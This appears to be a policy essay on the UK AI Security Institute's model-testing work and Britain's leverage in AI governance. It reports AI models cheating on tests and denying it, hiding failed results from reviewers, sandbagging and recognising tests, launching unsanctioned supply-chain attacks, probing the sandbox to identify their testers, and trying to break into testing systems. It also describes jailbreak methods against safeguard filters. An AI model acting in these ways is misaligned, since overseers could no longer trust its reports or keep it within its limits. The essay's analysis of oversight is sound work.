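# Can Britain's AI testing expertise earn it a lasting say in AI governance?

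## What Britain has, what it lacks and what would count as leverage

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests advanced AI models, including those of the leading American companies. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind, and several other governments have since set up their own. Britain has no company that trains the most advanced models, but its ministers hope that skill at testing other countries' models will give Britain a say in how the world governs them. Whether that hope is realistic depends on what companies and governments get from AISI's work and how easily they could manage without it.

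A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Such models are hard to judge because they are so general. One model may write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer, so its developer can't list in advance everything people will do with it, and often doesn't know exactly what a new model can do when training ends. The model therefore has to be tested. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. An evaluator might give the model a series of practice networks to break into, or spend a week trying to trick it into giving advice it is supposed to refuse.

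Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. It is valuable mainly because finding a dangerous ability before release gives the developer a chance to strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch, while a tester who finds it later can warn people about it. But an unreleased model is kept on its developer's own machines, so outsiders can test it only if the developer agrees. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download its parameters and test it without the developer's consent.

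### The institute

The idea that Britain might matter to AI mainly as a host and adviser predates AISI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces it to a House of Lords committee in 2018. The committee noted how little Britain was investing compared with the United States and China, warned that the country could end up as "a passive observer", and proposed that it convene a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019.

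The summit came four years late and with a different emphasis, when the government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ritchie and colleagues say 27 countries attended and credit Britain with the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. The countries at Bletchley also agreed to commission a shared scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the writing, and AISI provided the secretariat.

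AISI dates from the same month. It grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government unit that had been working since April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made the case for a permanent institute in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It said that the companies developing the leading models were running most of the evaluations themselves, and that no outsider could verify the results. It also argued that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. That argument bears directly on Britain's position today, since a private firm can't easily obtain a state's knowledge of chemical weapons, for example, even if it hires good chemists.

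The department also said that AISI "is not a regulator" and that it would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the accompanying press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change" and said that the new name reflected its focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime. Ten days later, in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the team had always had these priorities and did not concern itself with bias or free speech. But the department's founding paper of 2023 had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects of AISI's early evaluations, alongside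 misuse, weak safeguards and loss of human control. So on paper the remit narrowed, at least on the social side. This may have been sensible for a country seeking influence, since universities and charities can study bias, while few bodies can test a model against classified knowledge of weapons.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large for a government research team but small compared with the companies it tests. It lists more than 100 technical staff and, in its latest figure, £66m in funding per financial year. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing programmes worth more than £1.5bn, and over £15m to give in research grants. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, ministers announced an additional £120m for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards, but they did not say over how many years,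 so it can't yet be added to the annual figure.

The institute has always sat inside a government department, so it is part of the civil service and lacks a regulator's independence. On 22 July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The move puts AISI closer to the Prime Minister, but it also shows that a Prime Minister can reorganise AISI by announcement. So far governments of both parties have supported the institute. A Conservative government founded it, and Labour has kept it and given it more money.

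### What is missing

No British-owned company trains a leading general model. *The UK at the AI frontier* (2026), by the British innovation agency Digital Catapult, ranks Britain as the world's third-largest AI market but describes the United States and China as dominating frontier model development.

Google DeepMind, one of the best AI developers in the world, has its headquarters in London, but Google's management in California decides when its models come out and who sees them first. Google is also more answerable to the American government than to the British one. DeepMind was founded in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It kept a degree of independence for some years, until Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, treats the company as a symbol both of British talent in AI and of Britain's failure to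 compete at the frontier without American patronage. Britain still benefits from having the laboratory in London, because it trains people whom AISI can hire and British officials can meet its researchers without travelling abroad.

British companies and the government are trying to fill the gap. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reported in June that the British company Cosine had signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to help build a model called Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer. The plan is for a frontier model, so Cosine would have to catch up with companies that have far more computing power. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the government's autumn Budget funding for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700m. But part of that programme depends heavily on American companies. The government's new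 AI Biosecurity Lab, which ministers present as a national capability, will run with the help of up to £200m in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Researchers from the University of Oxford (2026) told parliamentarians that Britain hosts a good deal of computing infrastructure, but that foreign cloud companies own and operate the overwhelming majority of it.

### Leverage, and a seat

From here on, leverage means the ability to obtain something from others because they would lose something by refusing. Admiration and goodwill don't count. If an American company shares a model with AISI because its executives admire AISI's staff, Britain has access but no leverage, since the company can stop whenever it likes. But if the company would ship a worse or riskier product without AISI's findings, Britain can ask for something in return.

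Ritchie and colleagues name three sources of leverage over AI that Britain lacks: the United States' direct influence over the industry, the European Union's power to shape a market by setting the terms for entering it, and China's economic weight and technological dynamism. They rate Britain's record on AI safety highly but conclude that its international leverage is limited. If they are right, Britain has to rely on expertise for the kind of influence that other states get from several sources.

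A governance seat is a recognised role in setting or applying rules for frontier AI. Being consulted is less than that, but official language tends to blur the two, so it helps to distinguish four grades of influence.

The lowest level of influence is being informed, as when a company lets Britain examine a model or an ally passes on what it has found. AISI clearly has this much. The next level is being consulted, where somebody asks for Britain's view before deciding but can ignore the answer. AISI has some of this too. It says its closeness to the companies enables it to support their decisions about safety, though the companies still make those decisions.

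Setting technical standards would give Britain more influence. Suppose AISI works out how long a team should spend attacking a model's safeguards before anyone trusts them, and companies and governments elsewhere adopt the figure. Britain would then be shaping decisions in which no British official takes part. There are signs of movement towards this. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a parliamentary question, Baroness Lloyd (2026) pointed to AISI's agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts and its role coordinating the international network of testing institutes. In October the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised that AISI would take a significant role in "shaping our collective understanding of technical standards". The phrase is careful, since shaping an understanding of standards falls some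 way short of setting them.

The highest grade is a formal power to inspect a model or block its release. AISI has no such power, and developers give it access voluntarily. In the same speech Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate of four people to cover thousands of mills. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state had nobody to enforce them. The minister's point that rules need expert institutions behind them is fair, but AISI has the opposite problem, because Britain now has more than a hundred AI testers and no law for them to enforce.

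A governance seat covers the top grade and part of the one below. A country has influence if others copy its methods, but it has a seat only if they also recognise its role, for instance by naming its institute in an agreement as the body that maintains the method. This distinction matters for how long the influence lasts, because people who copy a method informally can switch to another without telling anybody.

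### Three tests, and one inequality

Whether AISI's expertise gives Britain leverage depends on whether others value its testing, whether they can get it elsewhere, and whether a third party can stop them from using it. Britain needs all three conditions in its favour, because even excellent testing brings little influence if a rival offers the same service, and none if a third party can forbid customers to use it.

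The questions fit together in a rough model of one decision: whether a developer lets AISI test a model before release. The developer shares the model when

A − S > C + P

Here A is the value of AISI's test to the developer, and S is the value of the best alternative test it could get from anyone else or from its own staff. If the developer can use both, A − S is the value AISI adds. C is the extra cost of involving AISI, through a delayed launch and the disclosure of commercial secrets. P is the penalty the developer expects from its own government for cooperating with a foreign one. P can be negative if that government wants allies to test its companies' models.

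Suppose, using invented numbers, that AISI's test is worth £10m to an American developer because it finds faults that would be expensive to discover after launch. The best substitute is worth £4m, and delay and disclosure would cost the developer £3m. Washington takes no interest, so P is zero. AISI's test is worth £6m more than the substitute and costs the developer £3m, so the developer shares the model.

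Now suppose American officials warn that companies may lose federal contracts if they show unreleased models to foreign governments. The developer has a £20m contract and puts the chance of losing it at one in four, so the expected penalty is £5m. This raises the expected cost of sharing the model from £3m to £8m, while the benefit remains £6m. The developer therefore withholds the model, even though AISI's test is as good as before.

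In this example, any risk above 15% would have been enough to deter the developer, since 15% of £20m is the £3m it stood to gain. To win the developer back, AISI would need years of hiring and research to make its test worth more than £12m, whereas officials in Washington only had to drop a hint. In 2026 an American restriction made this hypothetical problem a practical worry for the British government.

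The gap between the two sides also limits what Britain can ask for. Before the hint, the developer was £3m better off for working with AISI. It would have accepted requests that cost it less than that, perhaps a longer testing period or permission to publish some of the results, but it would have stopped cooperating if Britain had asked for anything more expensive. A developer can therefore cooperate happily for years while Britain has very little leverage over it, so cooperation alone doesn't show how much leverage Britain has.

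The model is a simplification, since executives don't calculate these values precisely and some may share their AI models because they think it right. A more serious problem is that A can differ greatly from the value of a test to everyone else. A finding that an AI model helps amateurs make a pathogen could be worth a great deal to the public but look mostly like a delay to a company about to launch. AISI exists to produce findings of this kind, and they are the ones that developers' self-interest can least be relied on to support.

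## What AISI's tests measure and how far they can be trusted

How much others would miss AISI's testing depends on what the tests can find and how far the findings can be trusted. Much of AISI's published work is about hacking, which is well suited to testing because an attack on a practice network either succeeds or fails.

Some of the hacking tests are short exercises that each test one skill, such as cracking a code or finding a hole in a website. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI has 95 of them in four grades of difficulty. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-grade exercises on average. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had passed 68.6%, and the older GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 about half. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is too small to mean much, since on a suite of 95 it would come to fewer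 than three exercises. Its 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is more likely to reflect a real difference. The easiest exercises no longer help to compare the best models, because every current frontier model has solved all of them since at least February, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

A real attacker has to combine many such skills. AISI tests for this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. In a range called The Last Ones, the model starts without a password and has to steal login details to work its way through about 20 machines to a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. This shows that the model can carry out the attack, but ten attempts are too few to show how reliably. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from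 3% to 56%.

### One test from design to publication

AISI's hacking test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, shows how an evaluation runs from start to finish. AISI began by asking whether a model could, without human help, break into a company with much better security than the older range, The Last Ones, had. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes that range as a small, weakly defended company network, and Mythos Preview had already completed it by April.

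The new range, Zero Energy, took five months to build, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI worked on it with SpecterOps, a security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for the model to find, so a model could succeed only by finding a route the builders hadn't intended.

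AISI then tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November, with the cyber safeguards switched off. The public version has safeguards, but testing without them let AISI measure what the model could do for someone who had got round them or stolen the model. Measuring how hard the safeguards are to get round requires a separate test.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes, and the medians were 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI needs results from older models as a baseline, because 12 successes out of 12 could otherwise mean the range was easy.

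AISI also found that the models got in by forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". When the best models solve a range every time, AISI can rank them only by speed and cost, so five months of work may already need replacing. The problem is likely to recur, because AISI has found that the length of hacking task models can complete alone doubles every few months, and that the doubling is getting faster. Any lasting advantage Britain has here lies in the people who can build new ranges, since each range goes out of date.

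The test probably makes GPT-6.2 Astra look more dangerous than it would be against a real company. Nobody was defending the network, as Thesis9 pointed out in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In a typical run, a real security team would have had 15 hours to notice the intruder, but Zero Energy can't show whether it would have. A setup error also gave the model a head start. This weakens the claim that the range had no planted way in, because an accidental opening can help an attacker as much as a deliberate one. Real networks have many such errors, so companies should still take the result as a warning, but it is weaker evidence about a perfectly configured network.

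OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of AISI finishing its tests. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for hacking under its own safety rules, and AISI said its test results supported that rating. Since the two agreed and OpenAI released the model, it's hard to tell whether AISI's tests affected the launch.

AISI set out its wider concerns about advanced AI in a four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, which his office published the next day. On 1 December AISI released the hacking results with a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), nearly two weeks after the model became available to the public. AISI also publishes broader surveys, such as its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which drew on two years of evaluations.

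### Biology, safeguards and loss of control

Tests for chemical and biological weapons can't work the same way. Testers can't ask a model to help make a pathogen and then check whether the pathogen works, so they rely on stand-ins, such as difficult questions about laboratory work or long written plans that experts can grade. A good score on these is weaker evidence than a break-in, because someone with an excellent plan may still fail in the lab.

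AISI also studies ways to prevent the misuse of biological AI tools. In October 2026 it reported on whether developers could make open-weight protein models safer by leaving dangerous data out of their training. AISI found the method effective and selective, but warned that fine-tuning, which is further training that anyone can give a downloaded model, might undo it. In a companion study, AISI tested whether coding agents (models that write and run software on their own) could rebuild a published biological tool from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool offers much less protection.

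AISI tests safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. A universal jailbreak is especially serious because it works on many different requests. In 2025 AISI and its US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen users' messages to Claude and its replies. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to hide forbidden requests in ciphers, and Anthropic changed the system's architecture and improved its filters.

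AISI also attacked the biological safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave it access that ordinary users don't have, including versions of the models trained to help with any request. Such access saves testers time because they can learn what information the models can provide before working out how to get past the filters.

This is better evidence of AISI's value to developers than the Zero Energy result, because Anthropic changed its product in response. Developers also have a selfish reason to want this work, since it can find holes in their filters before criminals do. Automation is making the work faster. In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

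Tests for loss of control examine what a model does without being asked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one such test, which the institute ran before OpenAI released the model. The testers asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a hacking exercise, then checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. A tool called Petri used other language models to simulate everything GPT-6 Astra interacted with, so its actions could not affect real systems. The testers turned off the filters that would normally block such attacks to see what the model would attempt without them.

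GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of AISI's simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). In a supply-chain attack, the attacker adds malicious code to software that other people rely on, and those people then install it themselves. GPT-6 Astra posed as fictitious people and slipped harmful code into mock open-source projects. AISI found that it behaved this way more often than the older models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

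AISI has also tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a reliable supervisor. Developers may increasingly want AI models to check the work of other models, because there is too much for people to read. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed. When it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, it missed them in 51%. This is surprising, because one would expect more information to help. The reviewer may have accepted plausible excuses in the written reasoning, but we can't tell from the percentages alone. We also can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra failed to notice the violations or noticed them and let them pass.

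Faisal adds that the model hid failed results from its own reviewers. This is more worrying than missing a violation, which could be due to incompetence, because hiding a result looks more like deception.

### What a government can add

Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, argues in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". This is a good argument for independent testing, which a university or a private firm could also provide. AISI's advantage over them is that it works with Britain's national security agencies and can draw on their classified knowledge.

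Suppose intelligence officers know that amateurs who try to make a certain toxin nearly always fail to purify it. AISI can then test whether a model helps with purification, and ignore its answers about steps that any textbook covers. A tester without that information might focus on the wrong step, and so raise a false alarm about a harmless model or, worse, pass one that helps amateurs purify the toxin.

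Outside experts can read about Zero Energy's design and argue about whether it resembles a real company, but they have to take a classified weapons test on trust. Close allies with their own intelligence services may be happy to do that, but other governments have less reason to. This matters if Britain wants those governments to accept AISI's findings as the basis for common rules.

The state's advantage also looks smaller in hacking than in weapons. The NCSC reviewed Zero Energy, but a private company helped build it. AISI worked with another company, Irregular, to study how much computing power such tests need. So AISI's best-known results come from the field where private testers can probably come closest to matching its work.

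### Testing without permission

AISI depended on OpenAI for early access to GPT-6.2 Astra and for a version without safeguards. It doesn't need the developer's help to test an open-weight model. Its staff can download the model, run it as often as they like, examine its internal workings and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

AISI has used this freedom to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose developers do not release the parameters. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In a joint assessment, also in July 2026, AISI and CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 also trailed the leading closed American models on hacking.

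Defenders can use the gap to estimate how long they have to prepare. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking skills, and remove its safeguards, starting some time between mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI's tests with the safeguards off are therefore more relevant than they first appear, because companies can use them to see early what criminals may soon be able to run themselves.

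The gap also gives a rough idea of what Britain would lose without early access. If every American company stopped cooperating, AISI could still use open-weight models to study roughly what the frontier could do half a year earlier. It could also test the public versions of closed models with their safeguards on, as any customer can. The loss would still be serious, because AISI wants to find dangers before models are released.

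However, the freedom to test open-weight models gives Britain little leverage. Other governments and private firms can download the same files, so Britain gains influence from this work only if it tests the models better or sooner than others do.

### Why a pass proves less than a failure

A test can much more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, which was enough to show that it could. If it had failed all ten times, AISI would have learned less, because the model might have succeeded on the eleventh attempt or with better instructions.

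The same problem is worse for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in n runs is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100 runs on average. AISI could run the test 100 times and still have a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need about 300 runs to be 95% sure of catching the behaviour at least once. If the behaviour occurred once in 100,000 runs, AISI would need about 300,000 runs, and a popular model may well carry out more tasks than that in a day.

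This calculation assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. The model may behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging.

Faisal reported that GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of runs. If a model suspected a test equally often and always behaved well when it did, only 45 of 300 clean runs would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The chance of missing the one-in-100 behaviour would then rise from 5% to 64%. This is a worst case, since a model can suspect a test without changing what it does, but the testers can't assume that suspicion makes no difference.

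It's also hard to stop a model from finding out that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. An agent that can do this could easily recognise a test.

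Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for the hacking results. If GPT-6.2 Astra knew that Zero Energy was a test, it still had the ability to break in. The supply-chain simulations are easier to dispute, because a model that recognises a simulation might attack freely, knowing that it can't hurt anybody. But in an AISI test that became public in August, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet, so this behaviour isn't confined to simulations.

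AISI has responded to the problem mostly with more research. It compared ten ways to detect sandbagging by running an auditing game, in which one team tries to spot models that another team has set up to sandbag. It has also studied how a model's surroundings affect whether it acts against its developers' intentions. This work is sensible, but it came before the test of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the 85% figure suggests that AISI still can't build tests that models reliably mistake for ordinary use.

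Testers also have limited time, and stopping a run early can distort the results. If AISI had stopped every Zero Energy run after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have become failures, because its median run took 42.6 hours, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would still have counted. The newer model would then have looked like a much bigger advance than it was, and the older one would have looked much safer.

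AISI has also found that raising the limits on computing power changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing. It responds by giving models larger computing budgets. This is affordable for Zero Energy, where the median run cost less than $500, but it doesn't help much if a developer gives AISI access to a model for only a few days.

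AISI also generally can't inspect a closed model's parameters as freely as those of a model it can download. It sees the inputs and outputs, and sometimes the reasoning in between, so it could miss a hidden ability that never shows in the answers. To reduce this risk, AISI has asked developers for unusual versions of their models, like those OpenAI supplied for the biological tests, and has researched ways to detect bad behaviour from a model's internal workings. It relies on developers' goodwill to get these versions, and it can use the detection methods only as far as its access to the internals allows.

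Even an alarming score may be partly false, because a model that finds a forbidden shortcut can score well without having the skill the task is supposed to measure. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that AISI caught all five models it examined cheating on hacking tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

In one case AISI accidentally set a model an impossible task. The model instead tried to get into AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. AISI now uses an automated monitor to search its test records for cheating. It treats the resulting counts as a minimum because the monitor may miss cases.

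AISI doesn't claim that its tests can show a model to be safe. In their letter to the Prime Minister, de Zoete and the institute's research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. This candour makes AISI's warnings easier to believe, but a developer who wants official assurance that a model is safe can't get it from AISI.

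## How AISI gets early access to models, and whether law could guarantee it

Developers give AISI their unreleased models voluntarily, and only legislation could require them to, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The companies have committed to some of this cooperation in writing, though to less than one might expect.

### What the companies have signed

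The British government has published a memorandum of understanding with each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, setting out what the two sides intend to do. All three memoranda are, by their own terms, voluntary and not legally binding, so Britain could not go to court to enforce them if a company stopped sharing its models.

The oldest is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). (DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.) Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it the day before Kyle announced AISI's new name. The memorandum is mostly about using AI in public services. On testing, the two sides agreed only to continue their joint research on AI systems' capabilities and security risks, and the memorandum does not mention unreleased models.

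DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is even looser. It says OpenAI's partnership with AISI "may" grow to include a new programme for sharing technical information, and it again contains nothing about unreleased models.

Google DeepMind promised more in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), under which it gives AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months, until about the end of 2028. But the memorandum doesn't define "priority", so Google could arguably hand over a model on launch day and still keep its promise. Demis Hassabis, who runs the London laboratory, signed the memorandum, but the party to it is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California.

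The laboratory has a second memorandum with AISI, on research. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) say it covers sharing the laboratory's proprietary models, data and ideas. They say the laboratory began working with AISI on testing in November 2023, the month AISI opened.

Microsoft followed in May 2026, announcing agreements with both CAISI and AISI in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The AISI agreement covers research on how to test for dangerous abilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* is a few sentences long and lists much the same topics. Microsoft mentions testing its frontier models with the two institutes, but neither announcement commits it to doing so before release.

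Companies may have agreed to firmer terms in private. Anthropic has referred to its "respective agreements" with CAISI and AISI, under which both institutes tested its filters before launch. Such an agreement could cover confidentiality or the length of a test. But the companies, ministers and AISI all call the arrangement voluntary, so it probably doesn't require any company to hand over its next model.

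In the published texts, Anthropic and OpenAI promised almost nothing about early access, but in practice they gave a great deal of it. On 8 July 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that AISI was already getting recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In August he told Sandle, a Reuters reporter, that AISI had early access to almost every Western frontier model, and that only the United States had anything similar. Four weeks later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and the published memorandum did not forbid this.

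### The model and everything around it

In the simplest form of access, AISI can send requests to a finished model and read its replies before the model is released to the public. This is enough to measure what ordinary users will soon be able to do with the model, but often not enough to explain the results. If the model doesn't answer a question about a toxin, the testers can't tell whether it lacks the information or a filter blocked the answer.

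For deeper work, AISI needs things that customers don't get. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the company supplied for the tests of its biological safeguards. AISI got models with some of their guardrails removed, prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

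Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI similar help, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It gave them design documents, details of known weaknesses and early versions of its filters, and let them see the filters' scores. A real attacker finds out only whether a message got through. Suppose a filter scores messages from 0 to 1 for danger and blocks anything above 0.5. A tester who rewords a message and sees its score fall from 0.9 to 0.6 knows that the change helped, even though the filter blocked both versions, and can try more changes like it.

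The help AISI gets makes its results harder to interpret. A weakness that took inside knowledge to find may be out of reach of most criminals, as OpenAI pointed out. But criminals have more time than AISI, and some may eventually find it.

AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Providing this access takes a lot of the developers' time. OpenAI's engineers did special work to set it up and met AISI's team about once a week, while Anthropic was in daily contact at the busiest stages. Deep access therefore depends on continued cooperation, and a company could weaken the relationship without refusing a request, simply by taking longer to answer.

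### What the companies got in return

The American and British institutes did different jobs in OpenAI's case. CAISI, the American institute, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. It found two new flaws and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

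AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained its filters. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and it set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

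OpenAI says that some of AISI's reports led to fixes. An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank, overstates what happened. It says that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed every one before GPT-5's release. But getting forbidden answers out of a chatbot is a long way from making a weapon.

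Anthropic's gains are harder to divide between CAISI and AISI, because the company credits most of the findings to "government red-teamers" (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) in general. Both tested its filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found jailbreaks that led Anthropic to redesign the filters, built an automated system that turned a weak attack into a universal jailbreak, and advised the company on what evidence it needed to support its claims about risk. AISI clearly contributed, but we can't tell how much Anthropic would have missed if it had worked with CAISI alone.

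British access to models has long gone together with American access. AISI and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. When the American institute made its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it planned to work closely with AISI on feedback to the companies, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses it. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. In those years a developer that gave AISI access was doing what the US government wanted, so P in the inequality above was probably negative.

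### The first Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but judged it too dangerous for general release and gave access to a limited group of trusted organisations. CEPA reports that AISI was the only non-American body given access to assess the model's safety, and that AISI published its evaluation within a week.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial plant, but it got stuck on the plant's ordinary office computers, so its skill with industrial equipment remained unknown. AISI advised organisations to take basic precautions such as installing security updates.

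AISI didn't explain in its write-up how it got the model or on what terms. It most likely got access because of its record. By then it had been testing Anthropic's models for at least a year and a half, and it had a suitable range ready to run. A government starting from nothing in April would have had little to offer Anthropic and would have needed months to build its own tests.

Mozur and Satriano (2026) reported in the New York Times that the model led central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere to take emergency measures. They quoted a critic who objected that a company could restrict access to such models by "opaque and unappealable" criteria. Britain benefited from those criteria, but it had no more right to appeal a decision than the countries Anthropic left out.

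### Why developers agree

The best-supported motive is free expertise. The companies changed their products because of what AISI found, and they wouldn't have spent engineers' time on the fixes if the findings had been worthless. Microsoft also says that testing for threats to national security takes knowledge that bodies such as CAISI and AISI "uniquely" hold, but this is weaker evidence than the fixes, because a company announcing a partnership is likely to praise its partner.

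Companies also hope to gain credibility. OpenAI writes that outside testing builds trust in its systems, and Microsoft says much the same. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists AISI among the organisations that have tested the company's models. The companies use AISI's name, but none of them has put a figure on its value. It may not be worth much to customers, since AISI won't tell them a model is safe.

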